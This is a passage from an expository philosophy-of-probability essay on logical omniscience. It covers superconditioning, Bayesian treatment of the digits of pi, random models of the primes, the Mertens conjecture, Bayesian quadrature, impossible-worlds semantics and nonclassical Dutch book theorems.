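Her new probabilities are 1/10 for A, 6/10 for B and 7/10 for C. Pettigrew proves that if someone plans to change her opinions in a way that breaks this rule, an opponent can choose bets before and after the change that together lose her money in every case. Some other combination of earlier and later opinions would also be more accurate in every case.

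In this example only one set of weights fits the old probabilities, but often many do. Suppose she has opinions only about A and B, and gives each a probability of 0.5. If the weight on "both true" is 0.25, her probability for A falls to 1/3 when she crosses that case out. If the weight is 0, her probability for A stays at 1/2. The rule allows any new probability for A from 0 to 1/2, so superconditioning rules out some responses to a logical discovery but doesn't always determine a single one. Garber had criticized Good's proposal for the same looseness.

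### Excuses for not thinking

If the list of cases depends on the person, it might seem that she can excuse any opinion by not thinking about it. Dogramaci objects that any statement might be false as far as somebody is concerned, so nobody counts as irrational under the theory. Pettigrew replies that each person can still have statements she must be certain of, even if no statement is one that everyone must be certain of. He has taught logic for years and has derived (p → q) → (¬q → ¬p) many times, so he no longer takes any case in which it is false to be possible. If a lapse left him only half confident of it, he would be irrational by his own standard.

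A related worry is that a sentence could be true in every case left on a person's list without her realising it. Pettigrew says this can't happen, because only her own thinking and experience remove cases from the list. The Sudoku makes his answer doubtful. Someone who reads a clue has, in the ordinary sense, ruled out every grid that conflicts with it. Once she has read all the clues, she has ruled out every grid but one, but she still doesn't know what goes in most of the cells. Pettigrew could say that she hasn't ruled out a grid until she has reasoned her way to rejecting it, but he would then need to say how much reasoning that takes. He deliberately leaves aside how people come to rule cases out.

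He has a better answer to the complaint that the theory permits laziness. Following Hacking, he appeals to Good's 1967 theorem. A person making a decision never expects free information to make the outcome worse, and she expects it to make the outcome better if it might change her choice. Reasoning takes time and effort, so she ought to do it when the expected gain outweighs them.

Suppose an exam asks the logic student whether Peirce's Law is a tautology, for ten marks. At 80 per cent confidence, she expects eight marks if she answers now and ten if she fills in the last two rows first. She should therefore fill them in, unless she could earn more than two marks elsewhere in the same minute. Someone who prices p at 0.60 and ¬p at 0.50 has even less excuse for not doing the work, because noticing that one sentence negates the other takes almost no effort. But the bettor need not work out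 the digit of π, because, as Savage pointed out, the computation would take too much effort.

The theorem also gives Pettigrew an argument for part of Smithies's view, that ideal thinkers should be logically omniscient but need not know every empirical fact. A thinker who could reason without time or effort ought to work out all of logic, but she might still need time or effort to find out how a coin had landed.

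For ordinary people, the expected gain depends on the probabilities they already have, which may result from bad reasoning. If the student makes a mistake in the third row and becomes certain that Peirce's Law is not a tautology, she expects to gain nothing by checking her work.

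## Probability in the practice of mathematics and computation

De Finetti claimed in his 1974 preface that it "makes no difference" to a forecaster whether digits are random or come from π. Mathematicians have often reasoned about fixed facts as if chance had produced them. Several of those facts have since been worked out, so we can check how accurate this reasoning was.

### Counting the digits of π

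In 1853 the English schoolmaster William Shanks published π to 607 decimal places, calculated by hand. The mathematician Augustus De Morgan noticed that the digit 7 was oddly rare. Samora (2026), in *The Afterlife of Pi*, reports that 7 appears only 44 times, while every other digit appears at least 56 times.

A fair ten-sided die rolled 607 times would give about 61 sevens on average, and the probability of 44 or fewer is a little over 1 per cent. But De Morgan picked out the 7 after seeing the counts, and the probability that at least one of the ten digits would appear so rarely is closer to 10 per cent. Part of the shortage also came from an error in Shanks's calculation at the 528th place. The correct first 607 digits of pi contain 50 sevens.

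De Finetti showed how to reason about such counts without assuming that anyone rolls a die. A person regards a sequence of observations as exchangeable if the probability she gives it does not depend on their order, so she finds "7, 1, 1" exactly as probable as "1, 7, 1" or "1, 1, 7". She may still learn from the observations, since a run of sevens can lead her to expect more of them. De Finetti proved that if she regards a sequence as exchangeable however long it gets, her probabilities are the same as those of someone who thinks a die with an unknown bias produces it and who has a probability distribution over the possible biases.

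Suppose she starts by treating all combinations of frequencies for the ten digits as equally likely. After N digits, n of them sevens, her probability that the next digit is a 7 is (n + 1)/(N + 10). Shanks's figures would give her 45/617, or about 7 per cent. Someone who was certain from the start that the digits are equally frequent would stay at 10 per cent.

Gronau and Wagenmakers (2016), in *Bayesian Evidence Accumulation in Experimental Mathematics*, compared these two attitudes on the first 100 million decimal digits of π. They calculated a Bayes factor, the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. Both hypotheses, equal frequencies and unknown frequencies, give the first digit a probability of 1/10. If the second digit differs from the first, its probability is 1/10 under equal frequencies and 1/11 under unknown frequencies, so the factor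 is 1.1 in favour of equal frequencies. If it repeats the first, the probabilities are 1/10 and 2/11, and the factor is 0.55. Each further digit multiplies the factor by the ratio of its probabilities under the two hypotheses.

After 100 million digits, the factor was 1.86 × 10³⁰ in favour of equal frequencies. Gronau and Wagenmakers also tried a rival hypothesis that was harder to beat, because its prior was equivalent to 49 earlier observations of each digit. The factor was still 1.92 × 10²². To check that the test could reject equal frequencies, they simulated 1,000 sequences in which one digit had a probability of 11 per cent. Within a million digits, the evidence was heavily against equality.

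These enormous numbers depend on the assumption that the order of the digits is irrelevant. The decimal 0.01234567890123456789…, which repeats the same ten digits forever, would do even better than π on this test because its digits are as evenly distributed as possible. But anyone who looked at it would see which digit comes next and would stop treating the digits as exchangeable. Most statistical tests of π have found no pattern that would help a forecaster. Gronau and Wagenmakers say their test is hard to extend to longer strings of digits, because there are 10ᵗ strings of length t and even trillions of digits soon become too few.

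The factor of 10³⁰ is also not the odds that all ten digits of π are equally frequent in the long run, which nobody has proved. Under both rival hypotheses, the frequencies never change. A number that matched π for a trillion places and then contained no more sevens would pass the test just as well. How seriously a person takes that possibility depends on her opinion before she sees the data, since the digits she has seen are not evidence for or against it.

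The bettor with a ticket on the quadrillionth digit hardly needs the conjecture, however. After 100 million digits, the ten counts are so nearly equal that both hypotheses give a probability very close to 0.10 that the next digit is a 7. If she regards the digits as exchangeable, the same probability applies to the quadrillionth.

### Primes and coin tosses

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers grow, and near a large number x about one whole number in log x is prime, where log is the natural logarithm. In 1936 Harald Cramér used this fact to model the primes as a random set that includes each whole number n from 3 upwards with probability 1/log n, independently of the others. *Large prime gaps and probabilistic models* (Banks, Ford and Tao, 2019) describes what such random sets have in common and how far the primes resemble them.

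A random set of this kind has on average about 78,630 members up to a million, with a standard deviation of about 270. There are 78,498 primes in that range, which is well within the usual variation. In general, for any ε > 0, the number of members up to x almost certainly differs from the integral of 1/log t from 2 to x by at most a constant times x^(1/2 + ε).

Banks and colleagues point out that the same statement about the primes is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the hypothesis in 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean, and the Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later. So the primes do behave like Cramér's random sets in this respect. Cramér could not have been sure of this, because a result about almost all random sets need not hold for one particular set. He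 called another of his results, about the gaps between primes, only "a suggestion" of how the primes might behave.

The model greatly overestimates how often neighbouring numbers are both prime. It gives n and n + 1 a probability of about 1/(log n)² of both being prime, which adds up to about 6,200 such pairs below a million. The only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two neighbours is even and 2 is the only even prime. Andrew Granville's version of the model easily corrects this by first discarding all multiples of small primes, then tossing coins for the remaining numbers with a higher probability of success to make up for those removed. Similarly, in his World Cup example, Mundici excluded the valuations with two winners before anyone set a price.

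Cramér's model has a remaining, less obvious flaw, which concerns the number of primes in short intervals. For x = 10¹⁰⁰, the interval of length (log x)³ starting at x contains about 12 million numbers, and the model predicts about 53,000 primes among them, give or take a few hundred. It also predicts that this variation becomes negligible relative to the count as x grows. Helmut Maier proved in 1985 that the variation does not become negligible. For any fixed exponent k > 1, there is a δ > 0 such that, for arbitrarily large x, some intervals of length (log x)ᵏ contain more than 1 + δ times the expected number of primes and others contain less than 1 − δ times that number.

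Small primes are again the reason. Of every 30 consecutive numbers, 8 are not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, but these 8 are not evenly spaced. Of the six numbers after a multiple of 30, only the first qualifies, though the average for six numbers is 1.6. Of the seven numbers from the 7th to the 13th place after it, three qualify, though the average is less than two. Maier replaced 30 with the product Q of all primes up to a limit that rises with x. He compared many intervals that start at multiples of Q, so the numbers not divisible by any of these primes are in the same positions in every interval. Primes are spread almost evenly over those positions. So if there are unusually many such positions for the interval's length, at least one of the intervals must contain unusually many primes, and if there are unusually few, at least one must contain unusually few primes.

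*Faster enumeration of primes* (2026) calls the deviations Maier constructed extremely small, but adds that his theorem should perhaps reduce our trust in the model.

According to *Faster enumeration of primes*, the obvious flaw in Cramér's model is that it does not account for remainders after division by small primes. The model is more reliable for longer intervals. *Small scale distribution of linear patterns of primes* (2023) notes that, given the Riemann hypothesis, it correctly predicts the number of primes in intervals slightly longer than √x. It may still be wrong about how much that number varies. Montgomery and Soundararajan, in *Primes in short intervals*, give evidence that for intervals of length about √x the variance is only half of what independent coin tosses would produce.

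### A pattern that held for 10¹⁶ cases

The Möbius function μ(n) is 0 if a square greater than 1 divides n. Otherwise it is 1 if n has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. The Mertens function M(x) is the sum of μ(n) for all n up to x. For example, M(6) = 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 − 1 + 1 = −1. In 1897, Franz Mertens calculated M by hand up to 10,000 and conjectured that |M(x)| is less than √x for every x greater than 1.

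Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele refuted the Mertens conjecture in 1985 without finding a counterexample, although computation seemed to support it. Three decades later, Hurst (2016), in *Computations of the Mertens Function and Improved Bounds on the Mertens Conjecture*, calculated M(x) for every x up to 10¹⁶. *A round of Pintz to celebrate oscillations in sums* (2025) reports that, after the first few values, |M(x)| never exceeds 0.571√x in that range.

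Kim and Nguyen (2025), in *On counterexamples to the Mertens conjecture*, explain how the conjecture was disproved. If it were true, M(x)/√x would be approximately a sum of waves in log x, one for each pair of zeros of the Riemann zeta function. Each wave is small, but the sum of their heights is unbounded, so the ratio must exceed 1 if enough of them peak together. Odlyzko and te Riele used a lattice reduction algorithm to search for values of x where many waves nearly coincide. They showed that the ratio rises above 1.06 for some x and falls below −1.009 for others. Kim and Nguyen have since proved that the first counterexample is below e^(1.96 × 10¹⁹), a number with about 8.5 quintillion digits.

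A person who regarded the values of x as exchangeable, and had seen 10¹⁶ successes without a failure, would have been almost certain of the next case and a great many after it. But small numbers are not a random sample of all numbers. Tadej Kotnik and Jan van de Lune suggested from their computations that the peaks of |M(x)|/√x grow like ½√(log log log x). This formula gives about 0.57 at x = 10¹⁶, very close to the recorded maximum, and does not reach 1 until x is around e to the power 5 × 10²³. Kim and Nguyen's counterexample comes much earlier, which casts doubt on the formula, but it still illustrates how slowly a pattern can fail.

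Comparing M(x) to a game of chance would have been a better guide to whether the conjecture holds than the table of values. Suppose we toss a fair coin to choose between 1 and −1 wherever μ(n) is not 0. The total is then a random walk whose absolute value exceeds √x about a fifth of the time and at some point exceeds every fixed multiple of √x. Anyone who took this comparison seriously would have rightly expected the conjecture to fail, but wrongly expected it to fail almost at once.

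Computation did refute a stronger conjecture, Robert von Sterneck's proposal that |M(x)| stays below ½√x for x above 200. *Practical Computations of the Mertens Function* (2026) reports that Neubauer found a counterexample near 7.76 billion in 1963.

### An integral with a margin of error

In numerical computation, people deliberately assign probabilities to fixed quantities, such as the value of an integral. Often the only practical way to estimate an integral, the area under a curve, is to evaluate the function at a few points. *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature* (2025) describes a method for doing this, which it traces to the statisticians Persi Diaconis (1988) and Anthony O'Hagan (1991). One chooses a probability distribution over functions, evaluates the actual function at some points, updates the distribution by Bayes' rule, and uses the result to estimate the integral.

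The distribution is usually a Gaussian process, which gives the function's values at any finite set of points a joint normal distribution. A simple example is Brownian motion, the path of a randomly wandering particle. Over a step of width h, the change in height has mean 0 and variance h. Once we know the height at two neighbouring points, our best guess in between is the straight line joining them. The estimate of the integral is therefore the sum of the areas under these lines, which is the trapezoid rule that students learn without probability. Each strip of width h adds h³/12 to the variance of the integral, so n strips of width 1/n give a total variance of 1/(12n²).

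Let f(x) = 4/(1 + x²) for x between 0 and 1. The integral of f over this interval is exactly π, so the unknown quantity is fixed, just as each digit of π is.

| Strips | Estimate | Standard deviation | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0000 | 0.289 | 0.142 |
| 2 | 3.1000 | 0.144 | 0.042 |
| 4 | 3.1312 | 0.072 | 0.010 |
| 8 | 3.1390 | 0.036 | 0.003 |

The first estimate is off by half a standard deviation and the last by less than a tenth, so the stated uncertainty is increasingly too large. A Brownian path is jagged at every scale, while this curve is smooth. Someone who knew that could choose a distribution over smoother functions and get a smaller margin of error from the same evaluations, and someone who knew calculus could work out the answer without them.

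A method is calibrated if the uncertainty it states is the right size. *Scalable Bayesian Quadrature via Operator-Adapted Features* (2026) studies calibration for evaluations with random noise, and gives two conditions under which the intervals contain the true integral as often as they should. The systematic error of the estimate must be negligible compared with the scatter caused by the noise, and the standard deviation that the method reports must match that scatter. These conditions concern how often the intervals would be right if we repeated the noisy measurements. The evaluations in the table above have no noise, so repeating the calculation would produce the same errors every time. We could test calibration there only by choosing many different functions and applying the same method to them.

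Philipp Hennig, Michael Osborne and Mark Girolami argued in 2015 that numerical tasks in general should be treated as problems of learning from data. *Hierarchical Bayesian Quadrature* (2026) calls Bayesian quadrature a prototype of this approach, because its uncertainty shrinks as the number of evaluations grows.

### Guessing an exponent

Sometimes there is no sequence of similar cases to learn from. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices in the obvious way takes about n³ multiplications. The exponent of matrix multiplication, written ω, is the smallest power of n that any method can approach. Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) recounts that Volker Strassen lowered the upper bound on ω to about 2.81 in 1969 and that others had lowered it to about 2.371 by 2024. ω can't be less than 2, because the product has n² entries, and many researchers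 expected it to be exactly 2. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) attributed this expectation to "a sense of how the world should be".

They were wrong. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released a proof that ω is exactly 9/4, together with a formal version in Lean.

An expert who had priced a ticket on ω = 2 at 0.90 would have lost most of her stake, but she would not have been incoherent in the sense that matters to someone without a proof. One bad result also doesn't show that her judgment was poor. Suppose she had also given the Riemann hypothesis 0.90. Under de Finetti's rule, her penalty would be 0.81 for the exponent and 0.01 for the hypothesis, a total of 0.82, while someone who gave both 0.50 would have a total penalty of 0.50. Two conjectures are far too few to show which of them assigns probabilities better.

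It is harder to say what price she should have put on 9/4. Until October 2026, when OpenAI published a method that achieves this exponent, she presumably had no reason to single it out from the other numbers between 2 and 2.371. If she had spread her remaining 0.10 smoothly over that range, 9/4 would have had probability 0, and conditioning on other results could not have raised it. Unlike someone betting on a die, who knows the six outcomes in advance, people working on a mathematical problem often find out only along the way which answers to put a price on.

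### When to pay for the answer

De Finetti's claim holds up well for a bet on a single digit of π. Someone who hasn't computed the digit and knows no pattern that would help can use the same odds as for a ten-sided die. The claim is less convincing for primes and the Mertens function, because mathematical facts are connected in ways that coin tosses are not. Someone who knows that even numbers above 2 are not prime has to change a random model of the primes before using it, and may have missed other connections.

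She can also pay to compute a digit of π, whereas nobody can sell her today the random digit that a machine will draw tomorrow. Savage's worry about the cost of the computation therefore becomes an ordinary problem of how much to spend.

In the integration example, we can work out the answer. Suppose that she must report an estimate of the integral and pay a penalty of 600 euros times the squared error, and that each evaluation of the function costs ten cents. With n strips she needs n + 1 evaluations. Her expected penalty is 600/(12n²), or 50/n², so she expects to pay

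0.10 × (n + 1) + 50/n²

in total. This is smallest at n = 10, where the evaluations cost 1.10 euros and the expected penalty is 0.50. But her actual penalty with ten strips would be less than a cent. Four strips would have been the best choice, at a total cost of about 57 cents. She overspends because she modelled a smooth curve as a random path, so her ignorance of its structure affects how much computation she buys as well as the estimate she gives.

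## Impossible worlds

The expert who priced a ticket on ω = 2 at 0.90 gave most of her weight to a mathematical impossibility. Representing her opinion as a weighted average requires cases in which ω is 2. Garber and Pettigrew get such cases by treating some sentences as single letters, so that the truth tables do not apply to their inner structure. Other logicians keep the structure and allow cases that violate the truth tables, which they call impossible worlds. An impossible world gives every sentence the value 1 or 0, but it may make p and q each true and p ∧ q false.

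The idea comes from the logic of belief. In 1962 the Finnish logician Jaakko Hintikka proposed that a person believes whatever is true in every world that is possible as far as she can tell. If all those worlds obey classical logic, every logical consequence of her beliefs is also true in all of them, so she believes it too. Hintikka (1975), in *Impossible possible worlds vindicated*, answered this objection by adding worlds that look possible to her but are not. Elliott (2017), in *Impossible worlds and partial belief*, credits Veikko Rantala with introducing the method explicitly in 1982.

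The method extends easily to degrees of belief, because a person's probability for a sentence can still be a weighted average of its truth values, but over a longer list of worlds. In the 1990s the economist Barton Lipman tried to derive such weights from a person's preferences, much as decision theorists derive ordinary probabilities.

### A world in which Peirce's law is false

The logic student who had filled in half of her truth table was 80 per cent confident of Peirce's law, ((p → q) → p) → p, and no weighting of the four valuations could represent that confidence. We can add a fifth world, w₅, in which p and q are false and every sentence shorter than the law has its usual value, but the law itself is false.

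| World | Weight | p | q | Peirce's law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| w₂ | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| w₃ | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| w₄ | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| w₅ (impossible) | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted average | | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

If she sells a ticket on the law at 0.80, she loses 0.20 in each of the first four worlds and gains 0.80 in w₅. Her average balance is 0.8 × (−0.20) + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0, so there is no Dutch book against her as long as w₅ counts. She has not ruled out w₅, but the bet cannot end that way. Whoever settles it will complete the truth table and collect a euro from her, whichever of p and q are true. Anyone who thinks her price is rational therefore needs Pettigrew's argument that only the cases she has not ruled out matter.

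In this model, completing the table also raises the student's probability for p, although a truth table is no evidence for p. When she crosses out w₅ and rescales the other weights, her probability for the law rises to 1 and her probability for p rises from 0.4 to 0.5. She had already filled in both rows where p is true, so the world where the law fails, w₅, had to be one where p is false. She can avoid this side effect by using worlds that also give a value to the sentence "Peirce's law is a tautology" and treating that sentence as independent of p. She then also crosses out some worlds where p is true.

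### When any assignment counts

If worlds may break the truth tables, the most permissive view is that for any set of sentences there is a world where exactly those sentences are true. Elliott shows how to use such worlds to produce almost any set of opinions, such as a probability of 0.7 for p ∧ q, only 0.5 for p, and 0.2 for Peirce's law.

| Sentences true at the world | Weight |
|---|---|
| p ∧ q, p and Peirce's law | 0.2 |
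| p ∧ q and p | 0.3 |
| p ∧ q | 0.2 |
| none | 0.3 |

The weights sum to 1 and give the three sentences those probabilities, even though p ∧ q implies p. The same method works for any finite list of sentences. In the geometry of de Finetti's theorem, the worlds for n sentences are now all the corners of an n-dimensional cube, and their weighted averages fill the cube. Every list of prices between 0 and 1 is therefore coherent. Even a bettor who prices p at 0.60 and ¬p at 0.50 avoids a sure loss, because both of her tickets pay in some world.

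We could exclude worlds where neither a sentence nor its negation is true. As Elliott points out, the probabilities of p and ¬p would then have to add up to at least 1. But a person could still be more confident of p ∧ q than of p.

Elliott's main objection is that, for every sentence a person has an opinion about, a model with unrestricted impossible worlds also gives her an opinion about something no sentence expresses. Probability theory normally assigns probabilities to sets of worlds, and if a set has a probability, so does the set of all the other worlds. With ordinary worlds, ¬p is true at exactly the worlds where p is not true, but with unrestricted impossible worlds, no sentence is true at exactly those worlds.

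One could restrict the worlds so that every such set has a sentence that expresses it. Elliott argues that, on weak assumptions, the only natural way to do this makes the worlds obey the truth tables for "not" and "and". Peirce's law would then be certain again, because p → q abbreviates ¬p ∨ q, which we can rewrite using only "not" and "and". One could instead give probabilities only to the sets that sentences express, but then the standard theorems that derive numerical probabilities from preferences or comparisons of likelihood would not apply. Elliott is inclined to keep the ordinary model and accept coherence, and suspects that people are more coherent than they appear.

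### When worlds must respect easy steps

A compromise would be to admit impossible worlds only if their faults are hard to spot. One version requires these worlds to obey a weaker logic. Intuitionistic logic, for example, does not prove Peirce's law, so the student could doubt the law if her worlds obeyed only intuitionistic logic. But she would have to be certain of every intuitionistic theorem, however long its proof. Skipper and Bjerring, in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, object that this replaces one kind of omniscience with another. The approach also gives the wrong reason for the student's doubt, since she doubts the law because she has not finished her table, not because she rejects classical logic.

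The philosopher David Lewis wanted to distinguish subtle impossibilities, which he found himself reasoning about, from blatant ones, but confessed that he did not understand the distinction. Bjerring, in *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience*, makes it precise by counting steps of reasoning. A world is blatantly impossible if one can get from sentences true in it to a contradiction, some A and ¬A, in at most one step. In terms of probabilities, his argument runs as follows:

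1. Anyone who is less than certain of a logical truth gives weight to at least one impossible world.
2. A logically competent person gives no weight to blatantly impossible worlds.
3. For every sentence A, each world makes at least one of A and ¬A true.
4. Every impossible world that meets the condition in premise 3 is blatantly impossible.
5. Therefore a logically competent person is certain of every logical truth.

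Premise 4 is the theorem that Bjerring published in 2013, and its proof is short. A world is a classical valuation if it gives every sentence the value that the truth tables require, given the values of the sentence's immediate parts. An impossible world must therefore violate the truth tables for at least one sentence and its immediate parts, and a person who knows the truth tables can derive a contradiction from that violation in one step.

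We can check this with w₅, where p and Peirce's law are both false. The law is ((p → q) → p) → p, which can be false only if (p → q) → p is true, so a world where the law and (p → q) → p are both false contains a blatant mistake. Suppose we repair w₅ by making (p → q) → p true. The mistake then moves to p → q, which can't be true or false without breaking a rule. If p → q is true, then p follows by modus ponens, the rule that takes us from A and A → B to B, but p is false. If p → q is false, then p has to be true, because an "if" sentence is false only when its first part is true.

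The theorem is correct, but premise 2 is stronger than it seems. Bjerring's definition measures how short the derivation of a contradiction is, not how hard it is to find. Suppose the quadrillionth digit of π is 7, and imagine a complete record of a calculation that gives 3. The record contains an elementary slip somewhere. Someone who can correct any such slip when shown it might still search for this one all her life, and it would be strange to call her logically incompetent for not ruling the record out.

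Bjerring himself suggests looking again at premise 3. In a world where p, q, p → (q → r) and ¬r are true and q → r is undecided, reaching a contradiction takes two uses of modus ponens, so the world is only subtly impossible. If we make q → r either true or false, one use is enough.

The argument about simple steps that Dogramaci discussed also applies to partial worlds. If a world contains every easy consequence of its contents, it also contains everything that a long series of easy steps can prove from them. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, make the same point about confidence. If a person's confidence never falls from one sentence to the next when the first obviously implies the second, she is at least as confident of the last sentence in a chain of such implications as of the first, even if nobody could see the connection between those two directly.

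### How much must each step preserve?

This last argument assumes that easy inferences preserve confidence perfectly, but degrees of belief allow them to preserve it almost perfectly. For example, a person might be certain of the premise of a proof with 100 easy steps, and give a weight of 0.001 to each of 100 worlds in which a different step fails and everything after it is false. Her confidence falls by 0.001 at each step and ends at 0.9, about what the student gave to the theorem she had checked once. This approach replaces premise 2 with a limit on how much weight blatantly impossible worlds may have. Somebody still has to choose the limit, and an opponent can still make a sure profit of a tenth of a cent on any one step.

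Mark Jago appeals to vagueness instead. He accepts that anyone who is not omniscient misses some easy consequence of what she believes, but holds that it is never determinate which one. He compares this to a row of colour samples that shade gradually from red to another colour, where nobody can say which is the last red one. Bjerring and Skipper, in *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience*, reply with a machine that believes p₁, p₁ → p₂, p₂ → p₃ and so on, and can use modus ponens only once. Its only easy consequence is p₂, so if it misses one, it misses p₂. This is a convincing counterexample for machines. Human reasoning has no such sharp limit, but even for humans Jago's proposal doesn't explain why a competent person can answer correctly when someone asks about the consequence she had missed.

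How hard people find an inference is partly an empirical question. A study by Federica Conte, listed in the programme of LUCI Lab's *Workshop Logic and Bounded Rationality* (2026), tests two theories of reasoning against the answers that more than 36,000 prospective psychology students gave to deductive problems.

### Adding what a person can work out

Bjerring and Skipper admit every impossible world, rather than trying to build competence into the worlds, and describe what a person could come to believe in n steps of reasoning. Each step can add sentences to her worlds. For example, if "it is raining" is true in one of them, a single step can add "it is raining or snowing" to it.

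Their version for probabilities has three main theorems. If a person gives A a probability of x, and B follows from A in n steps, then some reasoning of at most n steps brings her probability for B to at least x. If she can prove a sentence in n steps, such reasoning can bring its probability to 1. If B follows from A in n steps, such reasoning can make her certain of B given A. They have to redefine conditional probability for the last theorem, because P(A ∧ B) / P(A) makes little sense when A and B can both be true in a world where A ∧ B is false. They divide the weight of the worlds where A and B are both true by the weight of the worlds where A is true, and Bayes' theorem still holds.

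In this model, however, reasoning can add sentences to a world but never remove them. The negation of Peirce's law is true in w₅, and it stays true there when the student proves the law and the model adds it to w₅. She ends up certain of the law while still giving its negation a probability of 0.2. Bjerring and Skipper leave open how someone should respond to discovering a contradiction. The obvious remedy is to rule out w₅, as Pettigrew would.

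Francesco Berto and Jago object that the theory describes what a person can infer but not what she should infer. Skipper and Bjerring answer with Harman's warning against cluttering the mind. That is fair for consequences a person has no use for, but it doesn't help with a bettor who is offering tickets on p ∧ q at 0.70 and on p at 0.50. She could correct her prices in one step, but the theory doesn't require her to, so it still puts no constraint on her opinions at any one moment.

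Elga and Rayo restore some constraint by giving one person several probability functions, each of them coherent. They imagine two people looking at a six-letter crossword entry that ends in MT. Both can spell "dreamt", but only one thinks of it. The other would use the word correctly in an essay, so she has the information for one purpose but not for another. Their theory lists the situations a person may be in, with a probability function for each, and she acts on the function for her present situation. As her attention shifts, further obvious facts become available to her. Elga and Rayo acknowledge that the theory depends on a good list of situations, because a list that divides them too finely would record what she does without explaining it.

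### Belief and subject matter

Berto used impossible worlds in *Impossible worlds and the logic of imagination* (2017), but his later account of belief relies on subject matter. In *The Logic of Framing Effects*, Berto and Özgün (2023) start from the finding that doctors tend to favour surgery for some lung cancer patients when they hear that 90 per cent survive the first month, but not when they hear that 10 per cent die in it. The two descriptions are equivalent, and a doctor can see this without a long calculation. Berto and Özgün argue that doctors respond differently because only the second description makes them think about death.

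On their account, the content of a sentence consists of its topic and the set of possible worlds where it is true. "Not", "and" and "or" add nothing to the topic. Beliefs also come in two kinds, active ones in working memory and passive ones in long-term memory. Someone who believes that John is tall and handsome also believes that he is tall, because the topic of the second belief is part of the topic of the first. But William III, king of England in the 1690s, could believe that England could avoid war without believing that it could avoid nuclear war, since he had no concept of nuclear weapons.

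The account therefore removes the kind of omniscience that requires a person to believe consequences about topics she is not thinking about or has no concept of. She remains omniscient within a topic. Peirce's law and (p ∨ ¬p) ∧ (q ∨ ¬q) are both about whatever p and q are about, and both are true in every possible world. So on this account they have the same content, and the student cannot believe the second and doubt the first. Berto and Özgün do not claim otherwise, since they say that the framing they want to explain does not come from limits on computation.

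Other work adds the missing limits on reasoning. In *The Fundamental Problem of Logical Omniscience*, Hawke, Özgün and Berto (2019) combine topics with fragmented states of knowledge, so that a person may know two things without having put them together. In *Getting the Picture*, the economists Akerlof, Holden and Li (2026) model someone who has all the information she needs for a conclusion but fails to reach it because her working memory holds only a few pieces at once.

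Topics alone do not help the bettor with her ticket on O, the proposition that the quadrillionth digit of π is odd. If the digit is odd, O and O ∨ ¬O have the same topic and are true in the same possible worlds. So she could not be certain that the digit is either odd or not odd without also being certain that it is odd.

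## Bets settled by other truth values or by partial information

Impossible worlds violate the truth tables wherever a person might have made a mistake. Another approach replaces the truth tables with different rules for every sentence, so that a different logic settles the bets. De Finetti's theorem still holds, because the nearest-point proof does not use the truth tables. It needs only a point for each possible outcome, with the payments on the tickets as coordinates.

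Paris's *A note on the Dutch Book method* (2001) used this generality to extend the theorem to many other logics, including modal logics, which add "necessarily" and "possibly"; intuitionistic logic, which ties truth to proof; and paraconsistent logics, which tolerate contradictions. In each case, prices are coherent exactly when they are a convex combination of that logic's valuations.

Williams gives the example of a colour swatch on the border between red and orange. Let R be "the swatch is red", and suppose R can be true, be false or have a third status. In Stephen Kleene's truth tables, ¬R, R ∨ ¬R and R ∧ ¬R all have the third status whenever R does. The tables do not determine what a ticket on such a sentence pays. If the third status means "neither true nor false", the ticket should presumably pay nothing. If it means "both true and false", the ticket should pay in full, and if it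 means "half-true", it should pay half.

Suppose a bettor gives a weight of 0.5 to R being true, 0.3 to the third status and 0.2 to R being false. Her prices then depend on the reading.

| Meaning of the third status | R | ¬R | R ∨ ¬R | R ∧ ¬R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither (pays 0) | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0 |
| both (pays 1) | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.3 |
| half-true (pays ½) | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.15 |

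Each row is coherent under its own reading, and none would be coherent if the truth tables settled the bets.

The same geometry applies to the person who prices a sentence at 0.60 and its negation at 0.50. Her prices lie off the classical segment between (1, 0) and (0, 1), so she faces a sure loss. She still does if the "neither" reading adds the point (0, 0), or if the "half-true" reading adds (½, ½), which is already on the segment. The "both" reading adds (1, 1), and her prices are then coherent because they lie inside the resulting triangle.

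Paris also worked out which laws the coherent prices obey. Suppose every ticket pays 1 or 0, a ticket on a conjunction pays when both parts do, and a ticket on a disjunction pays when at least one part does. Let "θ implies φ" mean that the ticket on φ never pays less than the ticket on θ. The coherent prices are then exactly those that meet three conditions:

1. A sentence whose ticket always pays has price 1, and one whose ticket never pays has price 0.
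2. If θ implies φ, then P(θ) ≤ P(φ).
3. P(θ ∨ φ) + P(θ ∧ φ) = P(θ) + P(φ).

The rule P(¬θ) = 1 − P(θ) is missing from the list. It follows from the third condition if θ ∨ ¬θ always pays and θ ∧ ¬θ never does, as in classical logic. But θ ∨ ¬θ can fail to pay on the "neither" reading, and θ ∧ ¬θ can pay on the "both" reading.

Half-true sentences fall outside Paris's conditions because their tickets pay neither 1 nor 0. Gil Sanchez, Gyenis and Wronski (2022), in *Nonclassical probability, convex hulls, and Dutch Books*, found the laws for this case. The second and third conditions still hold, and so does the rule for negation. They add a fourth law:

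P(θ) = P(φ ∧ θ) + P(¬φ ∧ θ) − P(θ ∧ ¬θ ∧ φ ∧ ¬φ)

Classically, the last term is zero, so the law divides θ into the cases where φ is true and the cases where it is false. If θ and φ are both half-true, every term is ½, and the last one corrects for counting the same half twice.

### Degrees of truth

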